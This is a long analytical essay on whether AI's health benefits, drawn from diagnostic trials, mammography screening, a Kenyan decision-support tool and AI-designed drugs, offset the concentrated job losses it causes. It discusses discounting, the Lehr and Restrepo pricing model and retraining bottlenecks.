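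Graduates who never get a first job don't appear in layoff counts or studies of displaced workers' lost earnings, because they had no job to lose, but their losses may still last. *Understanding the Scarring Effect* links the cost of losing a job in a recession with the cost of starting a career in one, and argues that employers in skilled occupations demand more of applicants in bad times. If AI leads employers to raise their standards similarly, young people could suffer similar harm without a recession.

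Older workers have so far been less likely to lose work to AI, but they have more trouble recovering when they do. In the October article on Goldman's research, Lichtenberg reports that people displaced from AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. People aged 35 or over took about five weeks longer to return to full-time work, and younger people about three. Records going back to 1979 suggest a similar pattern with earlier technologies. Displaced workers who were young, college-educated or living in cities lost about half as much in earnings over ten years as the rest. Goldman cautions that it is too early to know whether AI's effects will differ by education and place in the same way.

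The evidence on AI points to large losses for particular groups of workers. Writers on technology sometimes describe its economic costs as diffuse, meaning that many people each lose a little, as in the spread version of the reference case. Goldman sees the effects in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Goldman's August report, which described the impact as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers." In a late October memo, Goldman warned that the effects had spread to finance, telecommunications and administrative services, so more people are exposed to a large loss. AI could also be holding down pay slightly across the economy, but neither layoff counts nor comparisons between occupations would detect that.

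The losses could become much larger. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns, when displaced workers lose the most. One in 11 American workers is about 15 million people. If each earned $60,000 a year and lost 2.5 years' pay, the average Davis and von Wachter found for recessions, the total loss would be about $2.25 trillion. At the official value of a statistical life, medical advances would have to prevent about 158,000 deaths to match that loss.

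## How large the health gains are, and when they come

No trial has yet shown AI preventing deaths on anything like the scale needed to offset trillions of dollars in losses. Most studies of AI in medicine test whether a system gives the right answer and don't count deaths. A right answer improves health only if the doctor would otherwise have been wrong, acts on it, and has a treatment that works.

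### Accuracy on hard cases

The widest gaps between AI and doctors come from tests of accuracy. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a paper in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a system of several AI agents that work like a panel of doctors, questioning a patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. Microsoft tested it on simulated patients, using 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and a set of more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the difficult cases correctly, while physicians diagnosed 36% correctly with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

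The physicians were generalists working alone, but hospitals usually send such difficult cases to specialists or teams. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, so the scores may keep rising as models improve.

An earlier *Science* paper tested a reasoning model from OpenAI on the records of real emergency patients in Boston. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), the model matched and often beat doctors at diagnosis at three points between arrival and admission. But the patients had already been treated, so the model's answers could not affect their recovery. Neither study gives a number of QALYs. If MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 33 more emergency patients in every 100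 than a doctor did, the health gain could be large or almost nothing, depending on how many of the 33 would have been harmed before someone found the doctor's mistake.

### Trials with patients

Researchers have tested AI on a much larger scale in breast cancer screening. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, software gave each mammogram a risk score, which clinics used to decide whether one radiologist or two should read it (Lund University). The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI.

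Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers and ordinary screening caught 73.8%, with the same rate of false alarms. The trial's main outcome, the number of interval cancers, is closer to a measure of health than these accuracy figures are. Interval cancers appear between screening rounds, after a mammogram that seemed clear, and tend to be more dangerous. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer, but the margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so chance could explain the difference. The researchers set out to show only that AI wouldn't raise the number by more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that standard. Any effect on deaths will take years to appear.

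Converting the result into QALYs takes another assumption. Suppose that for every ten interval cancers the AI prevents, one woman survives who would have died, and she gains 20 healthy years. Each one prevented is then worth 2 QALYs, and the gain is

(1.76 − 1.55) × 2 = 0.42 QALYs per 1,000 women screened

That comes to less than four hours of healthy life for each woman. Clinics would have to screen about 71 million women to match the 30,000 QALYs in the reference case. The margin of error runs from a gain of 1.23 QALYs per 1,000 women to a loss of 0.63.

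In poorer countries, AI may help most by checking the work of overstretched staff. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in rich countries, and in Kenya many patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma. In the trial described in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes and warn them of possible mistakes. They followed the patients for 14 days.

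Officers with the tool had 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 71% higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. Patients' health differed much less between the two groups. Treatment failed, for example because the patient died or still had symptoms, in 2.2% of cases with the tool and 2.0% without it. But the two groups of officers were unevenly spread across clinics, and at one clinic officers with the tool saw 329 of the 353 patients. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher.

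A panel of experts judged 92% of the most urgent warnings to be at least mostly safe and appropriate, but officers followed only a fifth of them in full. The tool might therefore do more good if officers trusted it more, though 4% of those warnings were unsafe or inappropriate.

Serious failures are rare in primary care, which makes a benefit hard to prove. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) quotes an estimate by Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. It also describes a clinical officer who thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a warning prompted her to listen to his heart, and she heard signs of a defect. A few cases like his could account for most of the tool's value without changing the average. The tool cost 4 cents per patient. If it prevents five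 failures per 1,000 patients, the researchers' central estimate, each one costs $8 to prevent.

### Drugs designed with AI

New drugs go through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in many more patients. At the end of 2025, regulators had not yet approved a drug designed by AI.

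Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is one of the best-known drug candidates developed with AI. Insilico used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule, which is meant to treat a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a phase 2 trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients in China took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 milliliters in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20 milliliters in the placebo group. Lung capacity is a measure of health, but each group had only about 18 patients, and the trial was too short to show whether the drug helps patients live longer.

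Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, has got further. Its owner, Takeda, reported success in phase 3 trials in December 2025. But the drug's designers relied heavily on software that simulates the physics of molecules, so it's debatable how much credit AI deserves.

A 2024 review by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90% of drugs discovered with AI passed phase 1 trials, well above the industry average. About 40% of those that reached phase 2 passed it, which is close to average, though the sample was small. If the pattern holds, AI is good at designing safe molecules but not yet better than people at identifying which biological process to target.

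### The ten-year forecast

Anthropic began marketing its shares in November 2026 with a video in which Amodei told investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade." The founders were more cautious in their letter to investors, writing that AI could "potentially" cure such diseases. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, replied that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years was impossible (Constantin). Marcus (2026), in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, objected that cancer is more than one disease and called the idea of curing mental illness so quickly "absolute fantasy."

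In a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argues that a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, account for most progress in biology. Millions of AI systems working as researchers might make such discoveries ten times as often, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take five to ten. He argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs have weak effects, which researchers can detect only by watching many patients for a long time. The essay's timeline started from the arrival of AI far more capable than any then available, and the essay set a different goal for each disease (EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026)). The video left out these conditions, including the goal for cancer, which was to cut deaths and new cases by 95% or more.

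Amodei's forecast has some historical support. The leukemia drug imatinib worked so well that US regulators approved it in 2001, less than three years after its first human trial. But Alzheimer's is a harder case, because researchers testing a preventive drug have to give it to people who are still well and then wait years to see who becomes ill. Pharmaceutical executives and doctors who reject the forecast stress that AI cannot skip drug development, trials and approvals (Shrivastav, in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*).

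Other critics think the main obstacle is a lack of biological data. AI has progressed rapidly in mathematics and programming partly because a computer can try an answer, check it and try again. In *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (Demsas, 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper expects AI to transform much else but doubts that it can cure cancer, because so many of the steps can't be checked this way. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, told the Center for Humane Technology that biology has no basic rules comparable to the laws of physics from which a system could work out the answers. She said medical knowledge has grown ever faster but the number of new treatments has stayed flat, which suggests that something other than a shortage of ideas is holding medicine back.

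Javorsky also compared the National Cancer Institute's $7.2 billion budget with the more than $540 billion that companies expected to spend on AI and its infrastructure in 2026. This comparison is less persuasive, because investors in data centers expect returns from every industry, and few of them would otherwise have paid for cancer research.

Better models could still shorten parts of the process. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, with four years of discovery, seven of trials and one of regulatory review. If AI cut discovery to one year and saved another year through faster recruitment and paperwork, the drug would arrive after eight years. To be on sale by late 2036, it would have to enter trials by late 2029. AI could therefore bring many drugs to market several years sooner, but still long after Amodei's deadline.

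Reducing the failure rate of new drugs might matter more than developing them faster. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI predicted side effects and responses well enough to raise the success rate from one in ten to two in ten, the same trials would produce twice as many treatments, however long each took. This would also help with the long decline in the productivity of drug research, a problem that *Must AI cure cancer?* ranks alongside the search for miracle drugs. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending halved about every nine years.

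People who accept that trials are a bottleneck can still expect enormous gains. In an online discussion of *the costs of caution*, one participant pointed out that scientists designed a COVID-19 vaccine very quickly and spent most of the time testing and manufacturing it. He expected AI to give medicine a massive boost, but not a century of progress at once. Another replied that the bottlenecks were real but that a leap of that size was still possible.

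### A patient who would rather wait

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, explained in a June 2026 essay in The Atlantic, *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, why she hopes for delays in AI despite her own risk of cancer. She carries a mutation that makes breast and ovarian cancer much more likely. She was 35 and had recently had her ovaries removed. Carriers like her have a one in four risk of breast cancer by age 40. Amodei was her mentor when she was a student.

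Pierson doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon, because the data come from slow experiments and trials, and researchers can't experiment freely on patients. She is certain that AI will contribute to a cure, but she thinks scientists have yet to make full use of existing systems. According to AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), she would wait longer for medical gains if slower deployment gave society more time to deal with the effects of AI on jobs, inequality, surveillance, warfare and people's sense of purpose.

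Pierson's view deserves attention because she would lose something from a delay herself. But she doesn't expect a cure to arrive in time for her, so by her own estimate she would lose little. She also writes that she would cheer for more powerful AI if curing cancer were its only effect, which differs from Teslo's view that cures couldn't make up for lost work even if they came. A patient who will die within a year, and whose only hope is a drug in its last trial, has much more to lose from a delay, and Pierson can't accept that loss on the patient's behalf.

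### What one decision adds

The benefits of medical AI as a whole are much larger than the benefits of one company's decision to release one system. Other developers may have similar models, and scientists would eventually find many of the same treatments without AI. The health that a decision adds is roughly

yearly disease burden × share averted × years brought forward × probability that the decision makes the difference

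Suppose a disease costs 10 million QALYs a year, which is about the burden of cancer in the United States if each of 600,000 deaths costs 15 healthy years. A release might lead to a treatment that averts 10% of this burden, and bring it forward by one year. If there is a 5% chance that the treatment depends on this release, the expected gain is

10 million × 10% × 1 year × 5% = 50,000 QALYs

The first two factors set the size of the prize, a million QALYs for each year in this example, and forecasters disagree about how large a share AI could avert. But the last two factors are the easiest to overstate, because developers tend to think of everything AI will achieve rather than what would happen without their own product. With the same disease and treatment, the total changes as follows:

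| Treatment comes forward by | 0.5% chance | 5% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 417 | 4,167 | 41,667 |
| 1 year | 5,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 5 years | 25,000 | 250,000 | 2,500,000 |

The largest figure is 6,000 times the smallest. A release would match the reference case's 30,000 QALYs if it had a 3% chance of bringing the treatment forward by a year, or if it were certain to bring it forward by 11 days. At Coefficient Giving's exchange rate, it would take 100,000 QALYs to offset the $12 billion loss in the spread version, which equals a 10% chance of bringing the treatment forward by a year.

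The factors also depend on one another. If AI makes cures easy to find, several companies will probably find them at about the same time, so any one release will matter less. An analyst is probably combining assumptions that are rarely true together if they pair the most optimistic forecast of AI's medical benefits with a high chance that one company's decision is crucial.

The same reasoning applies to job losses. If a rival would sell equally capable software three months later, withholding the system saves workers three months of pay, not ten years of it. A developer will underestimate the case for release if it applies this discount only to the cures, and overestimate it if it applies the discount only to the job losses.

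### When losses come first

An employer can cut jobs within months of buying an AI system, while a drug may take a decade to reach patients. If analysts discount health at 3% a year, a gain 15 years away counts for 64% of its full value (1 ÷ 1.03^15), so the 50,000 QALYs in the example would count as about 32,000.

In the reference case, the delay can reverse the verdict. Spreading the official US value of a life over its remaining years gave $614,000 per discounted year, and the release passed on that basis if the cure was immediate. If the workers and households still lose their money from the start, the calculation changes as follows:

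| Cure arrives after | Discounted value of the health gain | Spread version (loss of $12 billion) | Concentrated version (loss of $10.2 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | $14.7 billion | Passes | Passes |
| 5 years | $12.7 billion | Passes | Passes |
| 10 years | $10.9 billion | Fails | Passes |
| 15 years | $9.4 billion | Fails | Fails |

The usual argument for discounting health at the same rate as money is weaker for a cure. The argument is that postponing a health program would otherwise always look better, which assumes that the program yields the same number of healthy years whenever it starts. But a disease kills people every year, so if its cure is postponed by a year, the patients who die that year lose the chance to be saved.

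The formula's probability already accounts for the chance that a better treatment comes along or the project fails, so an analyst who also raises the discount rate for that uncertainty counts it twice. Analysts discount money partly because people will be richer and need each dollar less, but that is no reason to discount health, and people may pay more for health as their incomes rise. If the dollar value of a QALY grows by 2% a year, discounting those dollars at 3% is about the same as discounting the QALYs at 1%, and a gain 15 years away keeps 86% of its value.

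Official discount rates for health differ too. The UK Treasury has discounted most costs and benefits at 3.5% but health at 1.5%, while NICE normally uses 3.5% for health as well. A health gain 15 years away would count for 80% of its value at the Treasury's health rate and 60% at NICE's. The strongest argument for a low rate is that a patient's life matters just as much if she falls ill later. But analysts who accept this still have to discount money, so they should expect to favor cures over jobs more often.

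### Who receives the gains

The health gain from a drug depends on how many patients get it as well as how well it works. Drugs introduced in the 2010s cure about 95% of hepatitis C patients who take them, but about two-thirds of patients in the United States don't get proper treatment, according to coverage that Demsas cites. If the other third take the drugs, about 32% of all patients are cured, so a developer that entered 95% in the formula would overstate the health gain about threefold.

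The gap can be wider across countries. Combination therapy made HIV survivable in rich countries from 1996, at more than $10,000 a year per patient. Treatment became affordable for most African patients only after the Indian company Cipla offered a version for $350 a year in 2001, and millions had died by the time it was widely available. Amodei acknowledged the problem in his 2024 essay, where he was less confident that AI could reduce inequality than that it could invent new technologies.

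Software may spread faster than drugs because it costs so little to copy, and the Kenyan tool shows how cheap software can be. Agweyu and colleagues note that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in poorer countries occur among people who had already reached the health system, which suggests that better care could save many of them without new medicines. But most medical data used to train AI models come from rich countries, so their advice may not suit the diseases and clinics of poorer ones. AI for reading mammograms helps only women whose health system offers screening and who attend, and less deprived women are more likely to attend.

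Health gains are most concentrated when a treatment is expensive or the disease is rare. A cure for a rare genetic disease might give a few thousand patients decades of life each and do nothing for anyone else. Screening spreads health gains most widely. Gains against heart disease, cancer and Alzheimer's fall in between, because most people live long enough to be at risk but only some become ill.

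Because of this overlap, some displaced workers could gain more than they lose. About one American death in five is from cancer. If a release made the difference between a complete cure and none, a displaced worker who faced that risk and would gain 15 healthy years from a cure could expect about 3 extra healthy years. At Coefficient Giving's rate, her lost pay in the concentrated version is equivalent to 1.1 healthy years. Even if her cancer were 30 years away, her expected gain would be about 1.2 years after discounting at 3%, slightly more than her loss. But few releases will make the difference between a complete cure and none. She would also need health insurance that covered the treatment, and many people in the United States lose their insurance along with their job.

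## Whether the health gains require the job losses

In the reference case, the cure and the lost pay come as a single package, at $400,000 per QALY. Suppose the developer could instead release the system only to hospitals and laboratories, and this would produce 90% of the health gain with 10% of the lost pay. That release would add 27,000 QALYs at a cost of $1.2 billion, or about $44,000 each, which is within the limit that NICE now applies to new medicines. Opening the system to every employer would add the last 3,000 QALYs and cost another $10.8 billion, or $3.6 million each, far more than any official value of health would justify. A developer that looked only at the package might approve all of it without noticing the narrower option.

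### Why they might come together

General-purpose models already do much of the medical work. The tool that checked clinical officers' notes in Kenya ran on GPT-4o, which also drafts marketing copy, and much of the improvement in Microsoft's diagnostic system reportedly came from stronger underlying models. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) points out that modern AI learns from examples and picks up abilities that nobody designed into it. A developer would find it hard to train a model that can read thousands of biology papers and plan an experiment but can't process an invoice. The most optimistic medical forecasts also assume millions of AI systems working as researchers, and such systems could do most office jobs too.

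The health gains and the job losses are also linked through funding. Training the best models is expensive, and the customers who can pay for it are mostly businesses, many of which want to spend less on staff. A developer that refused to sell automation might soon be unable to afford the models that help medicine.

Automation is a very inefficient way to pay for medical research directly, though. Suppose that in the concentrated version employers pay the developer a fifth of the $12 billion they save on wages, and the developer spends a tenth of that on medicine. Workers then lose $50 for every dollar of research. Employers and their customers keep most of the difference, so the money isn't wasted. But a government could raise the same $240 million in tax at a total cost to the economy of about $340 million, according to the estimate in Walker's study. The argument for funding research through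 automation is stronger if the revenue pays for general models that medical researchers everywhere then use. Even so, the revenue doesn't have to come from replacing people, because customers who use AI to do more with the same staff, as Amodei says he prefers, also pay for it.

### Why they might come apart

Some medical AI has no use outside medicine. The Swedish mammogram software can't do customer service work, and Insilico built its AI for drug research. Such systems can still reduce the need for labor within medicine. In the Swedish clinics, fewer scans needed a second radiologist, though a clinic short of radiologists may welcome that. Screening and some drug design can therefore go ahead without displacing many workers. The forecast of a century's progress in a decade, however, depends on general systems.

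Acemoglu and colleagues argue that developers can also choose what general systems do to workers. They define a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do, and illustrate the choice with hypothetical tools for aircraft maintenance. One would use cameras and sensors to guide an untrained person through each repair, so the airline would no longer need to pay for expertise. Another would help a trained mechanic handle harder problems by taking her photographs and test results, suggesting what to check next and completing the paperwork. Both tools would keep the planes flying, so the airline could get that benefit without making its mechanics' training worthless.

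They think AI is often better suited to helping experts than to replacing them, because a system that works alone has to be almost flawless, while an assistant can be useful despite its mistakes. A stethoscope, for example, can improve a doctor's diagnosis without being right every time. They think firms invest too little in such tools, partly because automation looks more profitable and partly because the AI field's highest goal is to build machines that exceed all human abilities. Their proposed remedies include public investment in AI for health care and education.

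The argument from mistakes weakens as systems become more reliable, and medicine may be one of the first fields where this happens. If a system diagnoses patients better alone than a doctor does with its help, keeping the doctor in charge harms some patients. The Kenyan officers had an assistant of the kind Acemoglu and colleagues recommend, and they followed only a fifth of its most urgent warnings in full. Better design or training might raise that share, but steering AI toward assisting workers can reduce the health gain as well as the job losses.

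The economist Joshua Gans makes a more basic objection in *wtf is pro worker ai*. He argues that the definition contradicts itself, because expertise is valuable partly when it is scarce, and a tool that gives more people an ability makes it less scarce. Universal schooling made literacy less scarce in the same way, and nobody calls schooling anti-worker. Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish five kinds of technology and count only one as clearly good for workers, the kind that creates new human tasks, as computer networks did for the electricians who install the cables. Gans doubts that anyone can predict which AI tools will do that. He also says that a case for intervention has to identify something the market fails to price, such as pollution, and he doesn't think Acemoglu and colleagues have made that case.

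Gans is probably right that a developer can't reliably sort its products into pro-worker and anti-worker ones, but it can still influence the direction of research through what it measures. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) notes that economists usually explain the direction of technology by prices and policy, and rarely examine how publication norms, leaderboards and test design shape it. Microsoft tested its diagnostic system against physicians working alone. If it tested physicians working with the system, its engineers would be rewarded for building a different product.

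### A price for each aim

In *Price of Intelligence* (2025), Nils Lehr and Pascual Restrepo work out how a company with a social mission should price AI. Lehr is an economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which published the paper, and Restrepo is at Yale and sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. They imagine a company with a monopoly on an AI system that does a certain kind of work exactly as well as people do.

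Their starting point is an old result called Lerner's rule, which gives the price that earns a monopolist the most profit:

(price − marginal cost) ÷ price = 1 ÷ demand elasticity

Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, which for AI is mostly computing. Demand elasticity is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If a unit costs $10 and the elasticity is 3, the company should charge $15, since its $5 margin is then a third of the price. Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 with a term that reflects all the company's aims:

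(price − marginal cost) ÷ price = M ÷ demand elasticity

M = 1 − μ + μ × sum of [g × (n ÷ q)] + λ × sum of [(1 ÷ w) × (n ÷ q)]

Each sum has one entry per household. The amount of this work that the household sells is n, its labor income before AI is w, and the amount of work that AI does is q. The other letters describe what the company cares about:

| Part of M | Aim | Effect on the price |
|---|---|---|
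| 1 | Profit | Keeps it at the monopoly level |
| −μ | Efficiency, or the total benefit to everyone | Lowers it |
| μ × sum of [g × (n ÷ q)] | Distribution | Raises it if the AI competes with poorer households, lowers it if with richer ones |
| λ × sum of [(1 ÷ w) × (n ÷ q)] | Stability in the labor market | Raises it |

The parameter μ (mu) is how much the company values a dollar of public benefit relative to a dollar of its own profit. If μ is 0.5, the company would give up $1 of profit to create $2 of public benefit. A lower price would be more efficient because a monopolist turns away customers whom it could serve at a gain to both. For example, someone who would pay $13 for a unit that costs $10 to produce won't buy it at $15.

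The welfare weight g accounts for distribution. It is measured as a difference from the average, positive for poorer households and negative for richer ones. The parameter λ (lambda) accounts for stability through the company's dislike of cutting anyone's wages. The λ term measures each loss as a percentage of the household's previous earnings, so a wage cut matters even for well-off households.

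To quantify the rule, Lehr and Restrepo used data on 525 occupations from US census surveys for 2017 to 2021. For each, they assumed that a company had built AI that could do the work at half the cost of labor. They set μ and λ at 0.5, took the distributional weights from the progressivity of the US tax system, and assumed that workers leave an affected occupation at 4% a year. They report markups over marginal cost, so a price of $15 on a marginal cost of $10 is a 50% markup.

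| Type of company | Markup at first | Markup in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Cares only about profit | 32% | 50% |
| Utilitarian (profit and efficiency) | 15% | 20% |
| Also cares about distribution | 15% on AI that replaces low-paid work, 14% on high-paid | 20% |
| Cares about profit and stability | Above 32%, especially for low-paid work | 50% |
| Has all four aims | 33% on AI that replaces low-paid work, 15% on high-paid | 20% |

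Most of these markups rise over time, because customers can hire people instead at first but lose that option as workers leave the occupation. But the markup on AI that replaces low-paid work falls from 33% to 20%, because a company that cares about stability has fewer workers left to protect.

In the model, employers can buy the same work from a person or an AI, so workers who stay earn only what the AI company charges. For a job that paid $60,000, the AI costs $30,000 a year to run. A company that cares only about profit charges $39,600 for it, and wages fall to that level. A utilitarian company charges $34,500, which is better for customers but cuts workers' pay by another $5,100. A monopolist's high price protects workers at customers' expense, so Lehr and Restrepo oppose adding a tax on AI to a price that market power has already raised.

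Competition would change that conclusion. They also worked out what a government should do if it controlled the supply of AI and cared about welfare and stability equally. It would start with a markup of 7% on AI that replaces low-paid work and less than 1% on AI that replaces high-paid work, then reduce both to zero. The markups can also be read as taxes in a market where competition has brought prices down to cost. Then the 3% token tax that Amodei suggested would at first be too low for AI that replaces cashiers and too high for AI that replaces lawyers.

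### Why distribution hardly matters in the model

Caring about distribution changes the markups by a percentage point or less. One reason is that when a company sells AI cheaply, customers buy about four times as much of the work from AI as people used to supply. The gains in profit and efficiency grow in proportion to that quantity, while the damage to wages is limited by the number of hours workers sell. The effect is stronger when AI is cheaper. If AI costs a fifth as much as labor, a company with all four aims behaves almost like one that cares only about profit and efficiency.

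The other reason is that low-paid workers don't all live in poor households. Cashiers have one of the lowest-paid jobs in the United States, but their households range from the poorest to about the 70th percentile of income, and average the 42nd. Many of the poorest households have no earnings, so protecting wages doesn't help them. Raising pay by a dollar in a low-paid job brings a distributional gain of only about one cent. Economists' households average the 90th percentile, and raising pay by a dollar in the best-paid jobs brings a distributional loss of 12 cents. When Lehr and Restrepo made the distributional weights ten times as strong, the markup on AI that replaces low-paid work rose by just one percentage point, while the markup on AI that replaces the best-paid work fell by half.

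Concentrated losses still matter, and the model leaves out some of the harm they do. Its weights depend on how rich a household is, not on how much it loses. The model also has no unemployment, so nobody in it spends a year looking for work or becomes ill after a layoff. Only λ accounts for the harm of a sudden fall in pay, and Lehr and Restrepo chose its value to illustrate what a cautious company would do. A developer that took the evidence on job loss seriously could defend a higher λ and charge more, at least in the first few years.

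Restrepo's position with Anthropic is relevant because the paper opposes taxes on AI. However, its main advice is that a company with market power should not use that power, and following this advice would cost a developer a lot of money.

### Adding health to the rule

Lehr and Restrepo's model has no term for health, but they do consider AI that creates new products without replacing anyone, such as new proteins that a developer licenses to medical laboratories. In this case the terms for distribution and stability drop out, leaving M = 1 − μ, and they conclude that the company should price these products close to cost. With μ at 0.5 and an elasticity of 3, the markup is 20%, compared with 50% for a company that only maximizes profit.

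Their formula extends easily to health, although they don't do this themselves. Suppose each unit of AI produces a health benefit worth v dollars that nobody pays for. A company that values public benefits at μ gains an extra μv from each sale, so the rule becomes

(price − marginal cost) ÷ price = M ÷ demand elasticity − μv ÷ price

Rearranging gives the price directly:

price = (marginal cost − μv) ÷ (1 − M ÷ demand elasticity)

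For a new medical product with a marginal cost of $10, the results are as follows:

| Unpriced health benefit per unit | Price |
|---|---|
| $0 | $12.00 |
| $2 | $10.80 |
| $4 | $9.60 |

The company should sell at a loss once the unpriced benefit exceeds about $3.33. The Kenyan tool cost 4 cents per patient. If that is the cost of running it, a company with μ at 0.5 should give it away when the benefit is worth at least 8 cents per patient. The tool prevented an estimated five failures per 1,000 patients, so the benefit reaches that level if preventing each failure is worth at least $16.

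The term v covers only benefits that the price leaves out. If a hospital already pays for the tool because it keeps patients well, counting the whole health gain in v would count part of it twice. When AI displaces workers and some of them die earlier as a result, v is negative and the price should rise.

The rule makes little difference to a developer that charges a single price for a general model. Suppose 2% of the model's use is medical and each medical unit has an unpriced benefit of $4. The average benefit across all units is 8 cents, which lowers a $12 price by about 5 cents. Charging less for medical use would have a much larger effect, if the developer could stop a call center from buying at the hospital rate. The developer can check fairly easily that a customer is a hospital, but it is harder to check that the hospital isn't using the model to replace its billing clerks.

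### How quickly employers adopt

A developer that can't separate the cures from the job losses may still be able to influence how quickly the losses arrive. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models how that speed affects workers. The model assumes that AI eventually automates 35% of labor tasks and varies only how long this takes.

Displaced workers in the model need retraining, and the economy can retrain only so many people a year, because teachers, places and credentials are limited. If twice as many people lose their jobs in a year, training places don't double, so each person waits longer. Those who finish enter the remaining occupations at about the same time, which lowers wages there. As retraining becomes slower and less rewarding, more people leave the labor force, for instance by retiring early or claiming disability benefits.

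Levy Yeyati compares a transition in which adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level with one that takes 4.4 years. In the faster transition, 26% of displaced workers leave the labor force permanently, compared with 8% in the slower one. The faster transition also brings the productivity gains sooner, but these outweigh the extra costs only if full adoption raises labor productivity by at least 7.2%. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) scenarios he uses range from about 4% to 9%, so the faster transition might or might not be worth it. Earlier cures would lower the 7.2% threshold, but the model doesn't include them.

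He also calculates the harm from displacing one more worker at the peak of the slower transition, in years of average earnings. It depends heavily on how many people the economy can retrain:

| Retraining capacity, as a share of the workforce per year | Worker's own loss | Loss to others in the queue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.25% | 0.76 | 0.31 | 1.07 |
| 2.63% | 1.22 | 1.29 | 2.51 |
| 1.31% | 2.67 | 1.85 | 4.52 |

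In the middle row, his main case, more than half of the 2.51 years falls on other people, because each additional person in the queue slows everyone else. Employers don't pay for that slowdown, so it is the kind of unpriced cost Gans asked for, but it justifies slower adoption rather than a particular kind of AI.

If the same worker loses her job five years after the peak, the total falls from 2.51 years to 1.22. Discounting at 4% a year would alone lower it to about 2.06, and the rest of the drop comes mostly from a shorter queue for retraining. Doubling retraining capacity lowers the total for a job lost at the peak to 1.07 years, so paying for training could help about as much as waiting five years.

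Delaying job losses can do more harm than good if it also delays a cure. If average earnings are $60,000, displacing 100,000 workers five years after the peak saves about $7.7 billion compared with displacing them at the peak. But if the cure is also delayed and the disease kills 2,000 people a year, 10,000 patients lose 15 healthy years each. That is a loss of $18 billion at Coefficient Giving's rate of $120,000 per healthy year for people earning $60,000. Discounting health at the same 4% reduces the loss to about $9 billion, which is still more than the workers save. If only the office software is delayed, the workers save the $7.7 billion and no patients lose healthy years.

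Levy Yeyati's estimates are for much larger job losses than AI has caused so far. At its peak, the slower transition displaces about 2.6% of the workforce a year, or more than four million Americans, while companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI in three and a half years. He gives displaced workers no extra weight, which makes the costs look smaller. He also counts people who leave the labor force as gaining free time worth 58% of their lost pay, a high value for anyone who wanted to keep working.

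### Anthropic's six weeks

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to strengthen security and improve alignment (making AI behave in line with human values and intentions). He said no particular incident had prompted the decision, and protecting jobs was not among his reasons.

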